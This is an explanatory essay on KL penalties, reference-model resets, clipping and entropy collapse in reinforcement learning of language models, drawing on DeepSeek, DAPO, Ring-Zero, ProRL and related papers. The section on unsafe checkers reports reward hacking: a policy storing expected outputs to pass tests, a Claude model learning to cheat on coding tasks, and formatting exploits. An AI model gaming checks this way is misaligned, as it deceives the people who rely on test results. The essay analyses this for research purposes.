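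Performance is another reason to drop the penalty. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that different domains benefit from different strengths of KL penalty, and that a weak penalty or none can give better results in mathematics. Shah and colleagues likewise found that scores rose as they lowered beta. Neither result is surprising, since the penalty subtracts from the quantity that the benchmark measures.

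### When the checker isn't safe

A checker rewards any program that passes its tests, so a policy can earn the reward without doing the task, even if it never tampers with the checker. Suppose a programming task asks for a function that sorts any list, but the checker tries it on only five lists. A program that stores the five sorted lists and returns the matching one passes every test. Anthropic's experiment with a Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks suggests that the consequences of such cheating can extend well beyond the code.

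Even simple formatting rules can have loopholes. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained models with one reward for a correct answer and another for following a required format. In one test, the format required the model to mark off its reasoning but not to stop after the answer. The model began to append endless garbled text, and its responses grew rapidly longer while its reward stayed flat. The researchers fixed this by requiring the model to mark its answer and end the response immediately afterward.

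These examples weaken the case for removing the KL penalty, but they don't necessarily justify keeping it. The penalty does little to discourage a program that stores the expected outputs, because such a program is fluent code. With a small enough beta, it does little to discourage even gibberish. The penalty for the 100-token nonsense string would be 46 points of reward at a beta of 0.04, but only 0.115 at 0.0001, the value that Tang and colleagues used for their main model.

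The argument from checkable rewards also doesn't cover all of RL, because developers want to train on tasks that no simple program can check. Tang and colleagues started with problems whose answers a fixed rule could check. Later problems were harder and their correct answers could take several forms, so they replaced the rule with a language model that compared each response with a reference answer. They used the KL penalty only in the first stage of RL, so at least some of the training without it appears to have relied on the language model's judgments. *DeepSeek-V3.2* similarly describes rule-based rewards for reasoning and agent tasks and, for general tasks, a reward model that uses separate criteria for each prompt.

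DeepSeek's earlier experience suggests caution here. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the company avoided neural reward models for reasoning because the policy could exploit them in large-scale RL. DeepSeek did use them for helpfulness and harmlessness in R1's second RL stage, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer training on preference rewards could lead to the same problem. It used this limit in addition to the KL penalty.

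### DeepSeek's moving reference model

DeepSeek kept the penalty even though it accepted that rule-based rewards were safer. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a KL coefficient of 0.001 for both R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by RL directly from its base model, and the first RL stage of R1. At that setting, a policy 100 nats from its reference model loses only 0.1 points of reward, while a correct answer earns 1.

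In both cases DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps. This reference reset sets the measured KL back to zero, so the penalty then applies only to new movement. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, or 26 periods of 400.

The formula for the optimum with 0/1 rewards shows how much resets can matter. Training to the optimum multiplies the odds of success by e^(1/beta). If the developers then reset the reference model and train to the new optimum, the odds grow by the same factor again. After n periods they have grown by

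e^(1/beta) × e^(1/beta) × … = e^(n/beta)

which is what a single period would allow with a coefficient of beta/n. A beta of 1 is strict, since it allows a factor of only 2.7 in one period. Over 26 periods, it allows a factor of about 200 billion, as a fixed reference model would with a beta of 0.038.

Real training needn't reach the optimum in any of the periods, and at a beta of 0.001 the penalty was loose before the first reset. But the calculation shows why a coefficient on its own says little about the total distance. A reference model that follows the policy can slow each period of training, but it doesn't hold the policy near the base model. (ProRL, a recipe for long runs that people often group with the KL-free ones, also keeps a penalty and periodically resets its reference model.)

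In V3.2, DeepSeek fixed a problem with the KL penalty. The usual GRPO estimate, k3, can produce very large gradients when the policy gives a token a much lower probability than the reference model does. If the reference model gives the token 0.5 and the policy gives it 0.001, the gradient of k3 raises the token's probability with a weight of about 500, before multiplication by beta. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes the resulting updates as noisy and reports that the noise can accumulate until it degrades sample quality and destabilises training.

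The correction multiplies the estimate by the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. When the two policies are nearly the same, differentiating the corrected estimate gives a weight of log 500, or about 6.2. The correction also restores the intended direction of the KL divergence for each token, which the usual GRPO version gets wrong. This work suggests that the company did not regard the penalty as obsolete.

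DeepSeek trained V3.2 on reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences in a single RL stage. One KL penalty may not suit all of these, because the risk that the model exploits its reward differs between, for example, a mathematics problem with an exact answer and a writing task scored by a reward model.

### Ring-Zero: first with a penalty, then without

The most informative case of removing the KL penalty is Ring-Zero, a project of Ant Group and several Chinese universities that appeared in July 2026. Tang and colleagues trained a one-trillion-parameter base model to reason without any human-written demonstrations. They kept the penalty for the first stage of RL and removed it for the rest.

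During the first stage, beta was 0.0001, and the researchers replaced the reference model every 400 steps. They raised the response limit from 4,000 tokens to 64,000, doubling it every 800 steps. The policy reached 84.2% on AIME 2026, but its responses had become long and repetitive, and training was becoming less stable.

Part of the instability came from the software. Large RL systems often use one program to generate responses and another to compute the updates. Rounding and other details differ between the two, so they give slightly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same parameters. Ring-Zero's method strongly reinforced low-probability tokens because a base model seldom writes the tokens that begin a careful derivation, but this also magnified the small differences between the programs.

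Tang and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty on a smaller model of 104 billion parameters, because they lacked the computing resources to run the comparison on the large one. Without the penalty, the gap between the two programs' probabilities kept growing, entropy collapsed, and the reward eventually crashed, whereas with it the gap stayed small and the reward rose steadily. They conclude that the penalty is vital for limiting drift. They didn't run the trillion-parameter model's first stage without a penalty, so we don't know whether it would have collapsed too.

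This seems to conflict with DAPO, which trained successfully without a penalty. A likely explanation is that the two recipes differ in how strongly they reinforce rare tokens. Tang and colleagues also compared four RL algorithms on the smaller model. The one closest to their own method learned fastest and was the least stable. DAPO's algorithm was the second fastest and second least stable, and ordinary GRPO ranked third on both. Whether a recipe needs a penalty may therefore depend on the rest of the recipe.

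Besides the KL penalty, a correction to the probability ratios kept training stable. In a separate comparison, a run with the standard ratio calculation collapsed within about 800 steps, and a previously published fix delayed the collapse to around step 2,700. The researchers' own correction, which uses the probabilities from the training program in the numerator of the ratio, prevented it. They recommend using the correction and the penalty together.

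After the first RL stage, the researchers took the unusual step of returning to the original base model and fine-tuning it for three epochs (passes through the data) on shortened responses from the trained policy. To produce these, they had the policy answer each question several times, kept its shortest correct response, and asked the model to identify redundant passages and cut them. They did not carry over the parameters from the first stage, but training on the policy's responses passed much of what it had learned to the new model. The new model scored 88.1% on AIME 2026 and had a much smaller gap between the two programs.

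The second stage of RL started from this fine-tuned model and had no penalty. Tang and colleagues reason that the model was already a strong starting point, so a penalty would have restricted exploration unnecessarily. They also changed the loss so that long responses no longer carried extra weight, which stopped responses from getting longer. The score rose to 92.5%, but the loss and the starting model had also changed, so the rise can't be credited to removing the penalty. A third stage, also without a penalty, taught the model to work within three length limits, and it scored 91.4% with the longest limit.

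Ring-Zero is evidence that a penalty can be important for training, but only weak evidence for premise 1. If the policy differs from its reference model by an average of 0.01 nats per token, the total over a 64,000-token response is 640 nats. At a beta of 0.0001, that reduces the reward by only 0.064 points, out of a maximum of 2. Such a penalty can influence training without holding the policy near the base model, as it did in the runs of Shah and colleagues at a beta of 0.005.

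### What changes when beta is exactly zero

There is also a theoretical reason to keep at least a small penalty. Dymetman points out that with a 0/1 reward and no penalty, every policy that always answers correctly gets the same score. On 347 × 28, a policy scores 1 whether it always uses long multiplication, always works out 350 × 28 and subtracts 84, or mixes the methods as the base model did. Among policies that are always correct, even a small penalty makes the objective favour the one closest to the reference model.

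In practice this preference can be negligible. At a beta of 0.0001, dropping long multiplication completely would reduce the reward by only 0.00014 points. Random variation in which responses the policy samples would probably affect the outcome more. If the reference model changes every 400 steps, the penalty will also come to favour whatever mix of methods the policy has recently adopted. So the mathematical difference between a tiny beta and none is sharp, but I expect it to matter little for whether a model keeps its base model's habits.

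### How common is removal?

The table lists settings from the recipes above and from two kinds of research experiment. *Listwise Policy Optimization* (May 2026), which introduces a new RL method, presents the objective with a KL penalty as standard. It then sets the penalty's coefficient, beta, to zero, "following recent advances", including DAPO.

| Recipe | KL coefficient | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
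| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DeepSeek-R1, first RL stage | 0.001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| DAPO | 0 | None |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Best strength varies by domain; weak or zero can help in mathematics | Kept, with a corrected KL estimate |
| Ring-Zero, first RL stage | 0.0001 | Replaced every 400 steps |
| Ring-Zero, later RL stages | 0 | None |
| *Listwise Policy Optimization* | 0 | None |
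| Shah and colleagues, fresh responses | 0.05 to 1 | The starting model throughout |
| Shah and colleagues, older responses | 0.005 | The starting model throughout |

On this evidence, dropping the KL penalty is common but not a general norm, and developers choose to do it according to the stage of training and the task. *Sparsity Curse* (June 2026), a paper on how RL changes a model's parameters, describes the penalty as "commonly added" in RL with verifiable rewards. A month earlier, *Listwise Policy Optimization* treated leaving it out as ordinary practice. Neither paper surveyed the field, so they show that both practices are in use but not which is more common.

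The coefficients in the table aren't directly comparable, because the recipes scale their rewards and combine tokens differently. But the strictest KL constraints appear in small experiments designed to study the penalty, while the three large runs with a reported coefficient above zero all combine a tiny beta with frequent resets. This pattern weakens premise 1 more than a simple count of recipes with and without a penalty would suggest.

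The word "regularisation" could also be misleading, because some newer methods penalise distance from a policy that changes during training rather than from the starting model. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, penalises distance from the policy that generated the responses.

All of these recipes come from published research. Yu and colleagues complained in 2025 that OpenAI had concealed key details of how it trained o1, its first reasoning model. We can't assume that the developers of the most widely used closed models kept a KL penalty, or that they removed it.

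## What restrains a model when there is no KL penalty?

Without a KL penalty, most RL recipes still limit how far the policy moves on each batch of responses, but their objectives don't limit how far it ends up from the starting model. In several experiments, policies trained without a penalty still stayed fairly close to the starting model. The best explanation is that RL trains a model on responses it was already fairly likely to write. However, these experiments used modest models and tasks, and a policy can be close by their measures and still give very different answers.

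### What clipping limits

RL systems often generate a large batch of responses, divide it into parts and update the model on each part in turn. After the first update, the policy being trained differs slightly from the one that generated the responses. The more it differs, the less reliable the responses become as a guide to improving it. A trust region is the range of policies close enough to the one that generated the responses for those responses to remain useful.

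Yao and colleagues compare several ways of keeping a policy inside this region. TRPO, from 2015, sets an explicit limit on the distance between the two policies, but its calculations are too expensive for large models. PPO, from 2017, uses clipping instead, as does GRPO. Let r be a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it, and let A be the reward of the response minus the average reward. For each token, PPO maximises

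min(r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range. If ε is 0.2, a token in a good response stops affecting the update once its ratio passes 1.2, and a token in a bad response stops once its ratio falls below 0.8. Clipping doesn't pull a ratio back if updates for other tokens carry it past the limit.

Clipping does almost nothing on the first update after the system generates a batch, because every ratio is then 1, apart from small numerical differences between the generating and training programs. Clipping therefore restrains the model very little when a recipe makes only one update per batch.

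The ratio is also a poor measure of how much a policy has changed. Yao and colleagues give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.00001 to 0.001. Its ratio is 100, but less than 0.1% of the probability has moved. A token that falls from 0.99 to 0.80 has a ratio of about 0.81, which is within the usual limit, even though 19% of the probability has moved. A method called DPPO therefore limits the absolute change in the token's probability. Yao and colleagues' method, DRPO, keeps that limit but replaces the sudden cut-off with a smooth penalty that pulls the policy back. Neither method ties the model to its starting point, and clipping doesn't either.

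### How small steps add up

Each new batch comes from a newer policy, so the ratios start again from 1. Clipping therefore works like a KL penalty whose reference model changes with every batch.

Suppose a token has a probability of one in a million in some context, and each batch raises it by 28%, the upper limit in DAPO. After n batches its probability is

0.000001 × 1.28ⁿ

The one-in-a-million token's probability passes one half after 54 batches, or after 72 with the more common limit of 20%. A token that starts at 99% and loses a fifth of its probability with each batch falls below 1% after 21 batches. If the limit were instead an absolute change in probability of 0.2 per batch, the one-in-a-million token could become nearly certain in five batches.

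Real policies will usually move more slowly than this. A policy hardly ever samples a one-in-a-million token, so the reward seldom acts on it directly. The steps may also partly cancel. If a token's log-probability goes up or down at random by the same amount each time, 10,000 steps typically produce a net change of about 100 steps, compared with 10,000 if every step goes the same way. A reward that consistently favours some habit pushes the steps in the same direction, but only experiments can show how far policies move.

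### Why a policy might stay close anyway

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that RL tends to find solutions near the starting model even without a penalty. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and compared SFT with GRPO on each task. GRPO used a reward of 0 or 1 and no KL penalty. They also taught a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in simulation.

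The researchers trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare SFT and RL at the same level of success on the new task. To measure what the language model had forgotten, they tested it on six unrelated benchmarks covering areas such as general knowledge, instruction following and programming. RL left these scores almost unchanged, while SFT reduced them substantially. When the new task was mathematics, even a small gain from SFT came with a sharp drop in these scores.

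The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the starting model and the trained model, measured on the new task. A quadratic curve fitted to this divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in an image classifier small enough to train fully many times. In the classifier, three measures of how much the weights had changed explained only 34% to 58%.

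Shenfeld and colleagues also used the classifier to test whether RL itself was protecting the old abilities. The classifier had to answer an odd handwritten digit with any odd digit and an even one with any even digit, so many different sets of labels would have given perfect accuracy. They calculated which of these sets was closest to the starting network's own answers and used it for SFT. The resulting network forgot even less than one trained by RL. So SFT can also preserve old abilities if its training data stay close to what the model would already have produced.

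RL gets such data automatically because the policy generates its own responses. On the chemistry task, reinforcing only the policy's correct responses did about as well as GRPO. Learning from both correct and wrong responses from outside sources caused about as much forgetting as SFT.

In the earlier multiplication example, four of the eight responses were correct, three by long multiplication and one by the shortcut. If we discard the wrong ones, each correct response doubles in probability, so the distribution moves log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original. No policy that always answers correctly can be closer. SFT on demonstrations that use only the shortcut would move the model by log 8, or 2.1 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, RL with a 0/1 reward converges to the closest always-correct policy that the network can represent.

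The theorem identifies the closest solution as the one RL favors, but it doesn't limit how far away that solution is. In the earlier one-in-a-million case, it was 13.8 nats away.

The direction of the KL divergence also matters. The measure that best predicted forgetting averages over what the *starting* model would write, whereas a KL penalty averages over what the *trained* model writes. If a policy comes to show a one-in-a-million behaviour half the time, it is 6.2 nats from the starting model by the penalty's measure but only 0.69 nats by the forgetting measure. A low value on the forgetting measure shows that a model still does much of what it used to do. It is little evidence about whether the model has also started doing something new, which matters more for the small-update argument.

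### When every correct policy earns the same reward

The theorem in *RL's Razor* depends on the path that training takes because, without a penalty, a 0/1 reward scores every always-correct policy the same. Dymetman shows with a short derivation that the closest of these policies is the filtered model, f, which keeps the correct responses in their old proportions. Let q be the starting model's chance of answering correctly. For every correct response, the starting model's probability π₀(y) equals q × f(y). Any policy π that always answers correctly therefore has

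KL(π ‖ π₀) = KL(π ‖ f) + log(1/q)

The last term is the same for all such policies, and the term before it is zero only for f. But any mixture of correct responses earns the full reward, so a problem with two or more correct responses has infinitely many best policies.

*RL's Razor* suggests that training finds the filtered model anyway, or the closest model to it that the network can represent. One of Dymetman's toy experiments gives reason to doubt this. He used the three-token sequences described earlier, but with a model that could represent the filtered distribution exactly. He trained it from the base model with a very small KL penalty, calculating every gradient exactly to avoid sampling noise. The policy still collapsed towards a single answer. According to Dymetman, the strong early push for accuracy moved the policy towards one answer before it could get near the filtered model.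 The collapse was much less severe when he started from a policy trained with a moderate penalty.

Such a collapse can begin when gradient steps favor methods that are already common. Suppose a model has one adjustable score for each way of solving 347 × 28 and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. A plain gradient step raises each correct method's score in proportion to its current probability, so the score for long multiplication, which is three times as common as the shortcut, rises three times as much, and its lead grows. The theorem leaves out this effect because it treats training as repeatedly filtering the policy's responses and then fitting the result as closely as possible, which ordinary gradient steps don't do exactly.

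Both results could apply to a real run. Learning from its own responses would limit the policy to methods the starting model already used, and the less common ones would disappear. The policy would still clearly resemble its base model but would be less varied.

### Do small changes to the weights mean small changes in behaviour?

Another argument that RL changes little is based on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. *Sparsity Curse* compares published models with the models they were trained from and counts the weights that stayed the same to within 0.00001. GRPO left 70% to 77% of the weights unchanged in four 1.5-billion-parameter models and 86% in one 7-billion-parameter model. SFT left only 2% to 22% unchanged in most of the SFT models. But the ranges for RL and SFT overlap, since SFT left 60% unchanged in one model, while a different RL method left only 47% unchanged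 in a 7-billion-parameter model.

Shenfeld and colleagues traced such figures to rounding. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a format with a precision of only two or three significant digits. A weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012, so rounding may erase a smaller update. When the researchers repeated their training in a more precise format, performance was identical and the sparsity disappeared. The unchanged weights are therefore evidence that many individual updates were very small, rather than that RL acted on only a small part of the network, and even 14% of a 7-billion-parameter model is about a billion weights.

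Changes like these can still have large effects on behaviour. *Sparsity Curse* averaged the weights of pairs of models trained from the same base. Two of the 7-billion-parameter models, both trained by RL on mathematics, scored 72.5% and 80.1% on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The averaged model scored 63.0%, below the base model's 71.5%. An average of two SFT models scored slightly above the better of the pair. An average of a mathematics model and a coding model, both trained by RL, scored 15.2% on a programming benchmark, compared with 36.6% for the coding model alone. RL had pushed fewer than 2% of the weights in opposite directions in the mathematics and coding models.

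The updates from different RL runs were also nearly at right angles to each other, as two unrelated directions in a space with billions of dimensions almost always are. This suggests that a shared starting point doesn't determine which changes RL will make. But the runs used different data and settings, so chance may not be the only reason they diverged. In models of 1 billion and 4 billion parameters trained with PPO, the share of unchanged weights fell as training continued, so sparsity is a poor guide to longer runs.

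### A few tokens can redirect an answer

Comparing the models' predictions gives more direct evidence than comparing their weights. Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team (2026) did this in *Sparse but Critical* for several models, including the DAPO-trained model, whose developers hadn't reported its distance from the base model. At each token of responses written by the RL-trained model, the team measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between that model's next-token probabilities and the base model's. This divergence is a symmetric variant of KL that ranges from 0 to 0.69.

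Although DAPO has no KL penalty, the divergence between the trained model and its base model was close to zero at more than 83% of positions. With SimpleRL, a more conservative recipe based on GRPO, it was close to zero at over 98%. SFT on the same base model changed far more positions. Even where the DAPO model and the base model clearly differed, the DAPO model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time. This supports the idea that RL mostly amplifies choices that were already plausible under the base model, although DAPO also changed some of the base model's high-confidence predictions.

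The team then tested how much these differences mattered by swapping tokens between the models. The base model wrote a solution to a competition problem, but wherever the two models' predictions differed by more than a set amount, the RL-trained model chose the next token. The team also tested the reverse, with the RL-trained model writing and the base model choosing at those points. The table gives the results on AIME 2024. The token counts are averages per response and exclude swaps that produced the same token.

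| RL recipe | Model writing most of the response | Tokens changed | Share of response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | RL-trained model | 29 | 5% | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | RL-trained model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

*Sparse but Critical* interprets this as a targeted refinement of the base model. RL steers the model at certain points towards lines of reasoning it could already have followed, and the base model can generate most of the text in between. That is a reasonable account of the individual choices and good evidence for premise 4 of the small-update argument.

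For a whole response, though, the differences add up. Suppose the DAPO model gave each of those 280 tokens only twice the probability that the base model did. Together, those choices would be 2²⁸⁰ times as likely, a factor with 85 digits, and would add 194 nats to the log of the ratio between the two models' probabilities. The base model would practically never produce the full sequence, even though it may readily write each token in it.

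The method of comparison also makes the models look more alike than their finished answers would. At each position, both models predict the next word from what the RL-trained model has already written. Suppose someone asks for help with a fraud, and RL has changed only the first word of a 500-word reply from "No" to "Yes". Given that "Yes", the base model may predict the remaining 499 words almost as well as the RL-trained model. The comparison would then show near-zero divergence at 99.8% of positions, even though the base model refuses and the RL-trained model helps.

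The swapping experiment used the RL-trained model at every token to decide where to intervene, so the result doesn't mean that the base model was only 280 tokens away from solving the problems by itself. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet replacing them made the reasoning go wrong. Some of the "critical" tokens may therefore reflect how sensitive long solutions are to small changes in wording, rather than recognisable decisions about how to solve a problem.

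### What happens to knowledge from pretraining

A policy could stay close to its starting model on mathematics and still get worse at predicting ordinary text. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, using a model with 0.76 billion parameters. They trained it on about 354 billion tokens of pretraining text and 18 billion tokens of mid-training data, then gave it 12,000 RL updates on mathematics problems. Before and after RL, they measured how well it predicted unseen documents of the kinds used in mid-training, which included web text, code and reasoning traces.

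Without a KL penalty, the average prediction loss rose from 1.435 to 1.509 nats per token, which means the model gave the correct next token about 7% less probability than before, as a geometric average. Its average score on two mathematics benchmarks rose from 12% to 25%.

Other benchmarks hardly showed the loss. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, stayed at 37%, and coding scores rose by three to four percentage points. The score on one set of science questions fell from 31% to 28%. These results are broadly consistent with *RL's Razor*, which also found little change on benchmarks, but they show that a model can get worse at predicting text without scoring lower on most benchmarks. Such a model's dispositions haven't necessarily changed, since it may just have become too confident in a narrower range of continuations.

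The training was also less favourable to retention than the setting in *RL's Razor*, because the model learned partly from responses written by older versions of the policy. In similar runs, the available responses came from policies 12 to 44 updates behind. *RL's Razor* didn't test this kind of training, although it is common in large RL systems. A separate run that used fresh responses had a smaller rise in loss, 0.047 nats instead of 0.074, but it also differed in other ways.

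Song and colleagues then added a KL penalty towards the original model, with coefficients of 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1. Prediction loss rose less with a stronger penalty, but the strongest one also substantially reduced mathematics scores, both on single attempts and in the share of problems solved at least once in many attempts. The penalty probably protected other knowledge inefficiently because it compared the trained model with the original only on responses to mathematics problems.

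For this small model, mixing a little ordinary training text into RL preserved its ability to predict text better than any of the KL penalties did. When this text, taken from the mid-training data, made up 0.1% of the tokens, the prediction loss ended slightly below its original level, with almost no loss in mathematics performance. At 5%, the prediction loss ended 0.147 nats below its original level. Part of that improvement is new learning rather than retention, since the model was still training on the kind of text used in the test. Coding scores were also four percentage points lower at 5% than after RL alone.

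## What changes when reinforcement learning runs for thousands of steps?

In each step of reinforcement learning (RL), the system generates a batch of responses and updates the policy on them. Over a longer run, small changes have more time to add up, and the policy has more chances to produce, by chance, behaviour that its starting model almost never shows. These effects mattered little when runs stopped improving after a few hundred steps, as many early ones did. NVIDIA's ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) kept a small model improving for about 2,000 steps, and its second version did so for more than 3,000.

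### Why early runs stalled

GRPO learns from differences between responses to the same prompt, and training tends to remove those differences. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a feedback loop that ends in entropy collapse: RL reinforces the higher-scoring responses, the policy concentrates on them, its entropy falls, and it samples fewer alternatives. In one logged run of a search agent, entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps. If those figures are in nats and every token were a choice between two options, the probability of the less likely option would have fallen from about 4.7% to 1.3%.

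A related problem is that more and more prompts get responses that are all correct or all wrong, which gives the policy nothing to learn from. DAPO's dynamic sampling addresses this. With 16 responses per problem, nearly every group contains both correct and wrong responses if the policy solves the problem half the time. At a success rate of 99%, only 15% of groups do, and at 0.1%, fewer than 2%. Entropy collapse makes this worse, even when the average score stays the same. For example, if a policy goes from solving each of two problems half the time to always solving one and never solving the other, it can no longer learn from either.

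Training for more steps can lower accuracy on the hardest questions. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition mathematics with no KL penalty. On the hardest questions, accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. On the easiest questions, it rose from 83.0% to 87.0% and then to 87.9% over the same periods, so the later training mostly improved what the model could already do.

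Entropy is only a rough guide to whether a run is going well. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that runs with lower entropy throughout ended with lower scores, while a drop in the last few steps made little difference. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that scores could keep rising without any loss of entropy, and that the relation between the two varied a lot by task. It attributes entropy collapse mainly to the tokens in better-than-average responses, which RL makes more likely. Too much entropy is also a problem, because random choices drown out the training signal. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), DAPO's higher clipping limit prevents entropy collapse but doesn't prevent a later stall.

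### How ProRL kept going

Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) give NVIDIA's most detailed account of the recipe in *Scaling Up RL*. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning written by R1, and trained it on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. They took the higher clipping limit and dynamic sampling from DAPO but, unlike DAPO, kept the KL penalty, with a beta of 0.0001. The shared components may be why people mistake ProRL for a KL-free recipe.

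Liu and colleagues argue that the case for dropping the KL penalty applies mainly to base models without fine-tuning. Their model could already write coherent reasoning, so they saw less reason to let it move far from its starting point. In their comparison, entropy fell sharply under plain GRPO without a penalty. Adding the small penalty slowed the fall, as did DAPO's clipping and an entropy bonus. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes the policy's choices more random, only delayed the fall. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers later methods, lists ProRL among the methods that use KL regularisation.

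The training consisted of eight consecutive runs, and the team made changes between them. When they extended the first run without changing anything, the model's score on a set of programming problems dropped sharply. They then made the current policy the new reference model, cleared the optimizer's stored state and continued. Later they added the instruction-following data, and the model began to repeat its answers without stopping, so they penalised responses that didn't end properly. They also doubled the number of responses per problem for a while, and finally doubled the length limit. With so many changes, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the resets.

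The reported improvements over the starting model averaged 14.7% on mathematics, 13.9% on programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The last figure probably overstates how much the model learned about logic. The starting model failed even simple arithmetic puzzles because it kept putting its answers in the wrong format, and Liu and colleagues note that the correct format was easy to learn. On several harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress. Liu and colleagues suggest that it lacked the skills or background knowledge for these and might need more fine-tuning before RL.

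NVIDIA's *Scaling LLM Reinforcement Learning with Prolonged Training Using ProRL v2* describes the second version, which covers five domains and more than 3,000 steps and also has a KL penalty. The team replaces the reference model every 200 to 500 steps, or sooner if the KL divergence jumps or validation scores stall, but no longer clears the optimizer. It applies a penalty on long responses only at intervals.

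*Scaling Up RL* mentions stable training over "hundreds of thousands of steps", but NVIDIA later reported 2,000 for the first version. The smaller number is much easier to believe, because Liu and colleagues used about 16,000 GPU-hours on 32 GPUs, or 500 hours of training. That allows 15 minutes per step for 2,000 steps. With 200,000 steps, the system would have had nine seconds per step to generate 4,096 long responses and learn from them.

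DeepSeek-R1-Zero had already trained for 10,400 steps, more than ProRL's 3,000. ProRL matters here because NVIDIA claimed that its long runs produced abilities the starting model didn't have.

### What a reference reset does to the penalty

Liu and colleagues introduced resets because the KL term came to dominate the loss as training went on, which made the policy's useful updates smaller. That is surprising at a beta of 0.0001, where a policy 100 nats from its reference model loses only 0.01 points of reward. The KL estimator may be part of the explanation. *Scaling Up RL* uses k3, which DeepSeek corrected in V3.2. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy gives it one in a million, k3 is about 500,000, which is still 50 after multiplying by beta. ProRL v2 uses a different estimator and caps the log-ratio of the two probabilities, so a single token can contribute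 at most 50 before multiplying by beta.

Whatever made the resets necessary, the earlier 0/1 calculation for DeepSeek's resets extends to any fixed reward, including a reward model's scores. Each period of training to the optimum multiplies a response's probability by the same factor, e^(r(y)/beta), before rescaling. Writing tₖ for the policy after k periods, and ∝ for "equal after rescaling",

tₖ(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(kr(y)/beta)

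The exponent kr(y)/beta equals r(y) divided by beta/k, so the result is the optimum of a single run with a fixed reference model and a coefficient of beta/k, as Ackermann and colleagues also state. As k grows, beta/k approaches zero, and the penalty limits how fast the policy moves but not how far it moves in total.

Resets also make the logged KL misleading. For example, a model might start with odds of success of one to a million. With a 0/1 reward and a beta of 0.217, those odds can grow by a factor of 100 in each period between resets.

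| Period | Success rate at the end | Logged KL, from the latest reference model | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.6 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.6 | 13.6 |

The logged KL in this run never exceeds 1.6 nats, although the policy ends 13.6 nats from where it began. Even the sum of the logged values is only 2.3 nats. To measure the true distance, a developer has to compare the policy directly with a saved copy of the original model. If the reference model had stayed fixed at the same beta, the optimal success rate would have remained at 0.01%.

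Resetting the reference model can improve a policy more than lowering beta does. Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and used a stronger reward model in place of human judges. This stronger model scored the summaries above human-written ones 78% of the time with resets and 62% with a fixed reference model, and no fixed beta closed the gap. They found that if training continues after the reward levels off, the gradients shrink and the policy settles where small changes to its parameters matter less. The reward model used in training was also more accurate there, so the next period of training began with a more accurate reward model. However, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with and without resets.

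The equivalence with beta/k therefore applies only to where training could end up, not to the path it takes. A run with resets may be less prone to exploiting a flawed reward than a run with a tiny beta, even if both move equally far from the original model.

### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

The dispute about long runs mostly concerns pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RL-trained models with their base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when k was large. A separate analysis suggested that the base models could already produce the RL models' reasoning paths. Yue, Chen and colleagues concluded that the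 base model limits what RL can achieve, whereas fine-tuning on a stronger model's responses can add new reasoning patterns.

NVIDIA claims the opposite for ProRL v2. It reports that both pass@1 and pass@k rose over thousands of steps, and that the model succeeded on tasks where the starting model always failed. It also reports that the model's outputs shared fewer word sequences with pretraining data, which it calls "true innovation". The lower overlap is weak evidence of new reasoning, since a change in style or formatting would have the same effect. Formatting could also explain why the starting model always failed some tasks, because a model that consistently uses the wrong format fails at any k. The announcement doesn't separate these cases from real gains in reasoning.

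For a single problem that a model solves with probability p,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a benchmark has two problems, and the base model solves one 10% of the time and the other 1% of the time. After RL, the model solves the first 95% of the time and never solves the second. Pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 47.5%, but pass@1024 falls from nearly 100% to 50%. A crossover like the one Yue and colleagues found shows that RL made some correct answers rarer while making others more common, not that RL taught the model nothing.

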